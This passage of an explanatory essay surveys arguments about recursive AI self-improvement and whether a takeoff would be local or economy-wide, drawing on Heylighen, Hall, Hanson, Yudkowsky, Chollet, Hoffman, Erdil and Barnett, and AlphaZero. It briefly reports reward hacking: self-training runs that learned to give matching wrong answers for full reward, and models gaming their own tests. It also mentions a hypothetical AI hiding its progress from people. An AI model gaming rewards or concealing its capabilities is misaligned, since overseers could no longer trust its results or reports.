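A loop can make large gains before it stalls. Starting from 0.01, the square-root rule produces a hundredfold increase, more than half of it in the first three steps. Heylighen does not rule out large early gains. If the fixed point were far above human ability, a sealed program could settle there and still be superintelligent.

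A different argument proves that a sealed program must eventually stop improving, but it has little practical force. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states, so a deterministic program that receives no input must eventually repeat itself. However, 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the program might pass every level of intelligence that anyone cares about before it repeats.

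### Thinking without a body

Heylighen's argument is a version of the argument from embodiment, which holds that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related worry, the "symbol grounding problem", in 1990. On this view, a machine's word "water" means nothing unless the machine has some sensory connection to water. Several critics have argued on these grounds that language models cannot understand what they write.

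In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) answers them by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense. He finds no good reason to call such a being impossible. It could do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could also think about itself, causes and possible laws of nature, and if it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science to explain them. But it could not fully grasp redness or know how to ride a bicycle.

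A pure thinker should be able to do mathematics and design programs, the skills that a self-improving AI needs most. This counts against the idea that such an AI must have a body. But a pure thinker could invent any number of theories about the outside world and would find it very hard to test them, which is close to Heylighen's complaint. Chalmers, however, asks whether a being without senses could think at all, and Heylighen asks whether it could keep getting better at thinking.

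Language models take in text, so they are not pure thinkers. Chalmers calls this an indirect sort of sensory grounding. The people who wrote about water had seen and drunk it, so their sentences connect the model to water. Chalmers notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardised exams as the version that could also process images. The computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues found that a model trained on text about colours arranges them in almost the same way as a model also trained on images. Language models seem to learn from text much of what people learn through their bodies.

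Giving the machine a robot body might not answer the argument from embodiment. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that a living thing is embodied because it constantly works to keep itself in existence and can revise how its own body functions, not merely because it has a body or moves through space. By this standard, a program that never moves could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot. If that is correct, embodiment is a reason to build a different kind of machine, and it no longer implies that people have to be part of the system.

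### Sealed AI in 2012 and 2026

In 2012, Heylighen denied that intelligence could arise in a closed system. Today's models write software and prove new theorems, mostly without bodies. They have gone much further with limited contact with the world than his theory would suggest. But they are not closed systems, since they were first trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. AlphaGo Zero came closest to succeeding as a closed system, because it used no human games. People still supplied the rules of Go, which served as its world, and the definition of winning, which served as its values.

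A more practical test lets a model that has already learned from human text continue learning alone. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on tasks it set for itself. The model both wrote short computer programs and predicted what they would print. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to the training data only if it worked and gave the same output both times. Accuracy rose from about 14% to roughly 70% with the filter, but without it fell below 1% under every reward the researchers tried.

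Some of the failed runs ended at the kind of fixed point that Heylighen described. These runs rewarded the model when its sixteen answers to the same problem agreed. It learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward, so nothing pushed it towards a better one.

The successful runs levelled off too. Pu and colleagues saw fast improvement for about 160 training steps, then slower improvement as the model reused old tasks, and then none. By the end, fewer than 1% of the tasks the model wrote were usable. This resembles the middle column of the table, where a large early gain levels off. The result comes from a small model and one narrow exercise, so it is little evidence of how far a frontier system could improve.

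Other work has found the same pattern. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on their own output reliably beat the model they started from and then plateau. When a model also supplies its own rewards for long enough, its performance can suddenly collapse. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that when language models talk to each other for many turns, they drift towards the same few states whatever the original topic was.

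Outside text helps a model learn from questions it writes itself, but the model also improves without it. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions from 20,000 documents and then answer them without seeing the documents. Its average score on a set of reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 43.9%. A version with no documents reached 40.7%, so about 60% of the improvement did not depend on them.

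The study also shows that a machine can get more out of the same text as training continues. Early in training, the model used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Much later, it used the same passage to write a problem about eclipses on an alien planet that took several steps to solve. Depending on text that people have already written is therefore different from depending on people to write more. People had to supply the existing text, much as others had to supply the uranium for Fermi's reactor, but they did not have to keep improving it.

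A fixed library also limits what a machine can learn. Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing a body of data cannot increase the information it contains about the world. A machine might find consequences in old measurements that everyone else had missed, but it cannot work out the result of an experiment that the measurements do not determine. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) acknowledges such a limit. Its method improved a model with no further training data, but the paper predicts that human knowledge of the physical world will cap the gains until AI systems can collect evidence themselves.

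This leaves open where the correction has to come from. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish autonomy from isolation. An AI that reads instruments and runs experiments may be able to find out when it is wrong with hardly any human help. They see the danger as a loop in which the same model proposes a change, sets the target and judges the result. Proof checkers and physical measurements can break that loop as well as people can.

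The amount of correction needed can also be surprisingly small. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each generation of an AI mixes the previous generation's output with some outside data. If the outside share is α, a fraction 1 − α of the previous generation's error remains. If the share starts at a half and falls to a third, then a quarter, and so on, the remaining fraction of the original error follows the same sequence, so the error shrinks towards zero even though the share of outside data does too. But if the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, about half of the original error stays for good.

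Heylighen was therefore right that a system needs correction from something other than its own output, at least to keep improving its knowledge of the world. General-purpose AI has also depended on people for its starting material. But the evidence does not support the further claim that people must remain involved.

### The global brain

The alternative to an isolated machine is the global brain, the worldwide network of people and machines that Heylighen compares to a nervous system for society. This network is not isolated, because billions of people in it see what is happening around them, act on it and care how things turn out. The machines store solutions and pass them on.

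Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, expected this network to acquire practical versions of four divine attributes within a few decades. It would contain all the knowledge needed to solve human problems, be available everywhere, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and serve the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He also expected problems along the way. Failures could cascade through a tightly connected world, and ideas that make people lose touch with reality could spread like parasites. People might lose abilities they no longer used, or turn against changes that came too fast.

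This forecast extrapolates existing trends and does not follow from the argument about the vat. Contact with the world removes one cause of stagnation for the network, but others remain. A global brain would also settle at a fixed point if useful discoveries grew harder to make faster than the network's ability to make them improved.

*From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) gives a newer version in which AI is more central. The philosopher Susan Schneider begins with "hyperintelligent" systems, which need not surpass people at everything. They can be "savants" like today's chatbots, with extreme abilities and serious deficits. One or more of these systems become a global brain when they are integrated with the leading apps and search engines and adapt as a whole. People become nodes in it when information flows both ways between them and the system, whether through an implanted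 chip or an ordinary phone.

Heylighen's network covers everyone and has no owner, whereas Schneider expects there may be several global brains, each growing around one company's services. Her main example is Alphabet, which owns Google. An organisation might keep such a system under control, or the system might develop goals that nobody chose. She also says that people who join a global brain might lose some of their freedom, as a cell in a body loses much of the freedom it would have as a separate organism.

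She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain, but not that they are essential to it. Someone whose phone reports traffic speeds is a node in a navigation service, yet the service would work almost as well if that person stayed at home. The macro-level view is right only if the network's ability to improve itself depends on what its human members contribute.

### Measuring AI against all of humanity

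In *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, Prescott (2013) argues that AI is better compared with what humanity can do together, using all its tools. He calls this enhanced collective intelligence (ECI) and traces it from red ochre and papyrus through the abacus and the telephone to computers and AI. People usually define the singularity by comparing AI with the brain power of one average person, which has changed little in about 100,000 years. Prescott grants that AI could overtake that, but objects to the definition.

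Prescott cites Chalmers as someone who compares AI with an average person. Chalmers in fact requires AI+ to surpass the most intelligent person, but the objection applies equally to that standard.

On this account, runaway intelligence already exists in society as a whole. Science and culture have led to a larger, longer-lived and better-educated population, which produces more science and culture. AI is one more product of this process, so every advance in AI also advances the collective. In Prescott's notation, "AI+ implies ECI+", and AI++ implies ECI++. Because humanity would always have the AI, AI could never surpass humanity.

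This is nearly true by definition. A team of a chess beginner and a strong chess program never has to play worse than the program, since the beginner can always let the program choose the move, but the beginner may contribute nothing. In the same way, a collective that includes a self-improving AI could keep up with it while the people in the collective fell further behind. Prescott's argument is mainly about who gets overtaken, and it gives no reason why an AI could not start to improve itself rapidly.

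The argument also assumes that the collective can use the AI. Prescott considers a split in which a malevolent AI hides its progress from people, and dismisses it as a projection of human tribalism onto machines. But a company could also cause a split by keeping its best system to itself. Even if the collective has access, it may not benefit. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, an article by 28 scientists describes how these models can hurt as well as help a group's ability to deliberate and solve problems.

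Collective growth may also be too slow to count as a takeoff. Hanson argued, much as Prescott did, that cultural development would eventually produce AI++ levels of intelligence without an AI explosion. Chalmers replied that culture had taken about 100,000 years to produce an increase of that size, and that Hanson gave no argument for expecting another within centuries. Something new would have to drive the collective to grow that much faster, and AI is the obvious candidate.

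In a popular version for The Conversation, Prescott added that machines would need people to interpret the world for them for a long time. Prescott cited that year's RoboCup, where football-playing robots were still clumsy, and saw no real economic incentive to replace what people already do well. If machines did need people in this way, people would be essential to the loop, which the comparison with ECI alone does not show. But the point about incentives is doubtful, since a machine with human dexterity could do a large part of the world's paid work.

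### Earlier leaps as new social units

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, offer the most recent version of the view. All three work with a research team at Google. They consider the picture of one mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps did not happen that way. Each leap, they argue, created a new social unit of thought and left the individual's mental hardware as it was. They give three main cases:

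- Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat.
- Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, so that no individual had to rediscover all of it.
- Writing, law and bureaucracy built social intelligence into institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe.

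In their account, language models continue the sequence because the models contain a compressed residue of human communication. They also cite experiments in which a single model's reasoning resembles a debate. In their view, the next leap would come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, often in mixed teams called centaurs. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, with people still taking part.

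The first case does not fit the pattern well. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose work they cite, linked larger primate groups to larger brains. Social life may be why brains grew, but the growth was still an upgrade to individual hardware. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, reprints Yudkowsky's own list of earlier leaps, which includes the rapid growth of hominid brains about four million years ago, alongside civilisation and the printing press. Whether every past leap was social depends partly on which events count as leaps.

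Writing and bureaucracy are better examples, but those leaps may have been social for a simple reason. As Prescott notes, the human brain has barely changed in 100,000 years. During that time, people could improve their tools and the ways they worked together, but not the basic design of their brains. AI developers can change both the design of a model and the way its copies cooperate. Because the brain's design stayed fixed, human history cannot show which would matter more when both can change.

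If the next leap does need a new social unit, that unit might still consist of machines alone, like Hall's community of trading AIs. Even Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results, which is a kind of society without people. History is also no guarantee that the new unit would include us. Writing gave new powers to people who could already speak, but when human language appeared, the other apes did not become part of the new unit.

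The new social unit could also be small. Writing began in a few Mesopotamian cities and took thousands of years to reach most of the world. A company with a few thousand researchers and millions of AI agents would be a new social unit, with its own division of labour and shared knowledge. A takeoff there would fit the claim that intelligence grows socially but still happen at the micro level.

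## The view that the self-improving system is the whole economy

Heylighen's argument for the macro level depends on a theory about bodies and senses. A second argument, based on the division of labour, would apply even to a machine that needed no body. No company can make a modern computer alone. Chip designers buy software, software companies buy chips, and both rely on mines, power stations and customers who report faults. If each part improves mainly by using what other parts have improved, only the system as a whole can keep improving itself for long.

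### Scientists and science

J. Storrs Hall, who imagined the community of trading AIs, starts from science as an existing example of self-improvement. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall points out that a scientist's IQ stays roughly constant through life. The average IQ of scientists may even have fallen since Galileo's day, because there are so many more of them. Science has still kept improving, because a better instrument or method spreads from its inventor to everyone else. In Hall's view, the self-improving system is the stock of knowledge, and scientists only carry it.

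In an earlier paper, *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) argued that open-ended self-improvement must be possible for some kind of system, because science had kept improving itself without stalling. Researchers had tried for fifty years to write programs that improve themselves, but every attempt had stalled, and some called the idea "the bootstrap fallacy".

To explain the difference, Hall borrows an idea from John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought machines had to pass a critical level of complexity before they could build others more complex than themselves, a process that can become explosive. Below that level, what they build degenerates from one generation to the next.

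Hall applies this threshold to minds. Chimpanzees will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, so they fall below the threshold. The average person may be just below it, and a research scientist just above. An AI that crossed the threshold would join a process scientists already carry on, so it would look like a faster scientific community. Hall therefore expected unlimited self-improvement to need a whole community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist, and thought this would make a takeoff slower than many people imagined.

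Hall doubts that there is a second threshold above which AIs would leave scientists as far behind as people have left chimpanzees. People could in principle carry out the steps of any program by hand, so enough people with enough time could work out anything an AI could. On this view, AI would speed up the growth of knowledge but not change the course it takes.

This shows what people could eventually achieve, but a takeoff depends on speed. An ordinary processor completes a billion steps in about a second, which would take a person doing one step a second about 32 years. If AI compressed two centuries of discovery into two years, that would be an intelligence explosion even if human scientists would eventually have made the same discoveries.

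Von Neumann's threshold also does not specify how large the community has to be, so a laboratory full of AI researchers might be above it without help from the rest of the world. Hall gives one reason to prefer a large and varied community. A single mind can become so set in its ways that it stops finding anything new, whereas science has mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his time. A laboratory that ran a million copies of one model would be as large as a scientific community, but the copies might not disagree with each other as scientists do.

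### Why a lone AI would trade

Hall also concluded that a single human-level AI would do much better to take a job as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware than to work only on improving itself. The calculation, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, assumes that about 30,000 people were working to improve AI. Together they improved it at about the rate of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, which Hall's figures put at roughly 60% a year. One researcher's share of that is 0.002% a year, so an AI that worked only on itself would hardly improve at all.

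Such an AI might grow until it could match the outside world's progress on its own, and then stop trading. Hall replies that this break-even point would keep moving, because once human-level AI is cheap, chip makers and software companies will use it too, and their products will improve as fast as the lone AI does. On this reasoning, an AI that tried to make everything for itself would fall steadily further behind the market.

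The calculation is a strong argument against the lone program, but a much weaker one against a laboratory. By Hall's figures, 30,000 such AIs would equal the whole field, and 80,000 Hours expects that existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of engineers. Hall can still reply that the rest of the world would have millions too, but only if the laboratory sells its best AI to everyone else or others can soon build one as good.

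Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because programming seemed to need the full range of human abilities. But programming is one of the first skilled jobs that language models have learned to do well, which removes one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow start.

### Hanson and the imaginary tool company

Robin Hanson opened the 2008 debate collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky with an invented business plan. A company called UberTool asks investors for millions of dollars. It plans to improve a set of tools, use them to build better tools, and keep the main improvements to itself. When its costs are low enough, it will suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

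The closest real attempt that Hanson knew of was by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. The team had understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, yet its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

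Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because the team's output fed back too slowly into its ability to produce more. The reply is fair, but Yudkowsky still has to show that the loop in AI would be much stronger. The two writers agreed on many of the conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. The lead can be large when success depends on a few crucial choices, but competitors stay closer together when their results leak, they share standards, and they buy supplies from one another. The writers disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

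By 2011, Hanson had narrowed the question to how many powerful insights into the general design of minds remained undiscovered. He thought such insights were rare. If there were many, an AI that embodied one might find the next faster than all the other teams combined. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his related belief that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. If so, a project would have to improve thousands of separate skills, with no master skill to improve first.

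Yudkowsky thought that the many visible flaws in human reasoning left room for quick gains beyond human level. Hanson objected that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. The flaws suggest that better minds are possible, but reveal little about how hard they are to design.

Hanson also drew on the only three events in history that have caused a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's capacities. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. Industry gave northern Europe a lead, but other regions copied it and traded with it. Hanson argues that the winners' share fell because copying became easier. The evidence covers only three events, and Hanson describes it as useful but weak.

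IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* extends the argument about small innovations to the world economy. If any large system of interacting parts improves smoothly, a system made up of such systems should improve even more smoothly, and the world economy, as the largest such system, should improve most smoothly of all.

However, smooth growth in the whole economy can hide a part that is growing much faster. Imagine a company that starts at a millionth of the size of the world economy and doubles every month. After 13 months, it would still be less than 1% of the world economy's original size, and world growth figures would hardly show it. Seven months later, it would be as large as that entire original economy. Smooth past growth shows that no company has yet done this, but it would give little warning if one were about to.

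AI research since 2008 has confirmed part of Hanson's position and contradicted another part. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and he was hopeful about Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of knowledge. Language models are much closer to the method he dismissed, and they have far outperformed Cyc. But he was largely right that AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, which the models got from human text, and that much of AI's progress came from cheaper hardware. Neither result shows where improvements will come from once AIs do most of the research.

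### Machines that already build machines

Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, questions whether machines that design machines would be anything new. People have always built their latest tools with their previous ones, and computers have long done calculations in that work that no person could. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that contain earlier ones. This loop ran for decades without any explosion. Naam observed in 2010 that the growth rates of Intel and Google had slowed as they became larger.

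Intel's loop, however, still depended on its engineers. In an exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that automating one operation brings only a marginal gain while people still control many of the others. If machines did 90% of the work instantly, for example, the whole job would go at most ten times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other 10%. At 99% the limit would be a hundred times, and at 100% it would disappear. Decades of partial automation are therefore a poor guide to what would happen once the loop no longer needed people.

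Vinding has a second argument, which this objection does not affect. Even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of chips and energy, and would then have to improve the entire economy to make further progress. Vinding therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode is basically a question about whether the economy can. This is plausible for the long run, but it leaves open how far software could improve before the shortage began.

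### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet published a stronger version of this view in 2017, in the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the same year.

Chollet first argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method does better than chance when averaged across all possible problems. Yudkowsky was clearly right to reply that almost all of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, a sensible observer expects heads again, though in a world without patterns that would be no better than a guess.

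Chollet wrote that people with extremely high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their surroundings, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little chance to use the gift. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly alike, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. In the same way, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans would fail too.

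Given that answer, we can't infer the limits of machines from the limits of people. The example from 10,000 years ago still shows how much a person's abilities depend on what earlier generations left behind. But an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that inheritance, so the example applies less to AI than it seems to.

Chollet also observed that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation may do it, through billions of people working over many generations, and Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI could no more do it alone than a person could. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook generations of Go players within days. One system can therefore outdo civilisation at some tasks, so Chollet's general rule is false. A narrower rule about designing AI could still be true, but Chollet needed to explain why AI design differs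 from Go. One possible reason is that a Go program learns the result of each game with little computation, while an AI designer may have to wait for an expensive experiment.

They disagreed most sharply about the pace of progress. Chollet argued that civilisation is already a self-improving system, and that it advances at a roughly linear pace because bottlenecks cancel out the feedback. His example was physics, which he said advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that such systems cannot grow exponentially. It does, but Hanson and Vinding treat the whole world economy as the self-improving system, and the graph is no evidence that a single laboratory can grow exponentially.

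Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed human bureaucracies, which he argued would not slow down a single unified AI. He gave no evidence for this explanation in his reply. Progress could equally have stayed linear despite a growing number of scientists because discoveries have become harder to make, which would slow machines down as well.

Chollet went too far when he wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to use ordinary computers. Progress might then be only fifty times faster, because experiments would still take time. Fifty is a guess, but Chollet's statement implies almost no speedup, which is very hard to believe.

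### Hoffman's model of self-improvement and trade

These exchanges leave open how much a project would gain by working on itself and how much by dealing with others. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* turns this question into a small mathematical model. Hoffman starts from a logical gap in the case for a single winner. Self-improvement has to be faster than anything the project could achieve by trading, not just fast.

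In the model, the AI's intelligence rises with *S*^α × *H*^β, where *S* is software, *H* is hardware, and the exponents α and β measure how much each contributes. The project can write its own software, but it has to earn money to buy hardware. Hoffman shows that the project grows fastest if it spends a share α/(α + β) of its effort on self-improvement and the rest on paid work.

If both exponents are a half, the project does best by splitting its effort evenly. Suppose it starts with 100 units of each ingredient, which gives it an intelligence of 100, and each unit of effort adds one unit of whichever ingredient it goes to.

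| Units of effort spent | All on self-improvement | All on trade | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 118 | 118 | 120 |
| 200 | 173 | 173 | 200 |
| 800 | 300 | 300 | 500 |

The choice between improving its own software and trading for hardware hardly matters to the project at first, but it matters a great deal later, because further improvements to excellent software help less and less on a small computer. If software counts for more, with an exponent of 0.9 against 0.1 for hardware, the project should spend 90% of its effort on its own software. It should stop trading only if extra hardware is worth nothing to it.

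The best split does not depend on the price of hardware, because two effects of cheaper chips cancel out. An hour of paid work buys more chips, but the project then has more of them, so each additional chip is worth less.

In the model, even a project that spends half its effort on trade can grow exponentially, or towards infinity if α and β add up to more than one. But Hoffman assumes that the project can buy any amount of hardware without pushing up the price. A project that needed most of the world's chips could not do this, so its growth would depend on how fast the chip industry could expand.

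### What secrecy changes

Hoffman's rule applies when a project cannot buy software. If everyone licenses or publishes their algorithms, anybody can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, one of them may build a large advantage.

In a simple example, ten projects all start with software that scores 1. Over a year, nine of them each find improvements worth 10%, while the leader triples the quality of its software. No two projects find the same improvement, and all the improvements can be combined.

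| Arrangement | Leader's score after a year | Each rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Leader neither shares nor borrows | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Leader borrows from rivals but shares nothing | 7.1 | 2.4 |

A leader that isolates itself loses more than half of its possible score, so isolation appeals only to a project that cares more about its lead than about its progress. Even then, the leader gets ahead only because it found more than its nine rivals combined. An ordinary project that cut itself off would reach 1.1 while the others passed it. A project that wants to dominate does best under the last arrangement, in which it reads everything that others publish and keeps its own discoveries secret. A company could then pull far ahead without being at all self-sufficient.

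In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities. Progress might be so smooth that nobody could dominate even if nobody shared. It might be steep enough that the outcome depends on whether people share. Or a single discovery might put one project too far ahead for others to catch up, even if everyone had shared everything up to that day. He thought AI belonged in the third group. The example above belongs in the second, where laws, contracts and leaks could determine whether a takeoff is local.

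### Automating everything or automating research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the current version of the economy-wide view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They agree that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work and that growth will then speed up enormously, but they deny that automated research will be the main cause.

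Part of their evidence is that little past growth came from formal research and development (R&D). From 1988 to 2022, the productivity of American workers grew by about 1.9% a year. Private and public R&D together account for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half came from giving each worker more machinery and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI creates the most value where it replaces the most expensive input, automating ordinary work would create more value than automating research.

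Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They list fourteen tasks that medical scientists do and judge that pure reasoning is enough for only six of them. The others involve handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. By the time machines could do all of this, they could do most other jobs too.

AI research might be an exception because it needs no physical laboratory. But Erdil and Barnett argue that researchers and computing power are hard to substitute for each other. They compare AI research to American manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of one input limits what any amount of the other can achieve. At 0.7, using the standard formula with both inputs equally important at the start, a hundredfold increase in research effort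 would speed up progress less than fourfold, and even unlimited effort would speed it up only about fivefold unless the supply of chips also grew. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is only a rough guide.

They call the result a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over one kind of work after another and the growing economy pays for more machines and AI. It could be very fast. The 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes its guests, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, as doubting an intelligence explosion but expecting an economy that doubles every year or two.

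A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so it pays to replace them even if the first AI workers are expensive to run.
- Research rewards the best idea and forgives many bad ones, which suits a system that is brilliant but unreliable. Surgery does not.
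- AI companies know this work better than any other and hold records of how their own staff do it.
- Few regulations require a human to do it.

So far, the evidence has supported the reply about the order of automation. Language models became strong at programming and mathematics well before they could do most ordinary jobs. But research is not fully automated either. Axios reported that people still set its goals and check its results. Erdil and Barnett also point out that earlier automation of parts of research did not cause explosive scientific progress. Like Intel's history, this is weak evidence because people still did the remaining parts.

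Figures on past growth are better evidence about where the value of AI will appear than about what will start the acceleration. Designing a vaccine may cost much less than vaccinating a country, but the vaccinations cannot begin until the design exists. Similarly, most of the economic gains could come from machines doing ordinary work, even if a burst of automated research had made them capable of it. Another point in the reply is that a lead in AI, chip design or weapons could give a country far more power than its share of economic output suggests, so governments might automate research in those fields first.

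The reply also describes a possibility between the laboratory and the whole economy, taken from Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. AI could automate research into both chip technology and software, so that better chips and better algorithms sped each other up. This loop would need the chip industry but not necessarily most other industries. A third loop, which also includes building more chip factories and accumulating capital in general, is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect.

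## The view that a takeoff stays in fields where results can be checked

The loop can spread to new kinds of work only if the machines can learn that work, whether it runs through software, chips or the whole economy. Some writers expect AI to become far better than people where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, and to improve much more slowly elsewhere. Such a takeoff would be narrow in skill, even if one laboratory ran it without outside help. Machines already play far better than people in board games such as chess and Go, where a computer can check perfectly who has won.

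### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*.
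2. A search program explores many continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried. How often it tries each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than *p* because it comes from looking ahead.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves from π. At the end, the rules give the result, *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
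4. Training adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π. The next games use the adjusted network.

Training reduces a single quantity, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong result, and the second is large when its first guess differs from the outcome of the search. The third keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. Searching makes a weak network play slightly better than it would alone. The network then learns to choose those better moves without searching, so the next search starts from a stronger player.

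In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer world champion, after four hours of training. In shogi, it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours. Training used about 5,000 specialised chips, and the full run for each game covered about 2.9 billion board positions. For Go, the 2017 paper reports that AlphaZero took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which contains a fuller evaluation, reports 30 hours. In that evaluation, AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six, although it examined only a thousandth as many positions per second.

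*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, against 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. By the standard Elo formula, the older program would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

This loop, like AlphaGo Zero's, never altered its own learning method. A stronger version of AlphaZero played no more games per hour than a weaker one. DeepMind's researchers improved the method between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, making changes that more self-play would not have produced. For instance, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a challenger won 55% of their games, whereas AlphaZero updated one network continually.

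The skill also stayed within one game. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered chess could not play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong, which is true of the learning method but not of the individual networks.

AlphaZero therefore had a very fast takeoff in one skill, but "singularity" is too strong a word for it. It was recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but getting better at chess never made the system better at learning. Chess also limits how far a player can improve, because nobody can beat perfect play, and many experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw. AlphaZero also had an exact simulation of its world, a definite result at the end of every game, and millions of attempts that each took little time and compute. Few other activities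 offer these conditions.

### Reed's argument

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), the writer Tom Reed argued that automated AI research would run into trouble wherever those conditions are missing. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Reed expects a sealed laboratory to produce models that score ever higher on its own tests without becoming more capable in general.

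Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to working as lawyers. Reed takes this as a sign that models become good at whatever they get to practise. AI companies now buy large numbers of automatically scored practice tasks. According to Mechanize, which sells them, one engineer typically spends a week building each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. If skill at AI research brought every other skill with it, companies would have little reason to pay for such piecemeal work.

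Reed then argues that, outside programming, the material a model would need for practice mostly does not exist. Programmers have put vast amounts of code on the internet, and code is what a model has to produce. Most other work leaves behind only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning to negotiate from books about negotiation to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without ever letting it play. A method that could learn from far fewer examples would not help in fields that have none.

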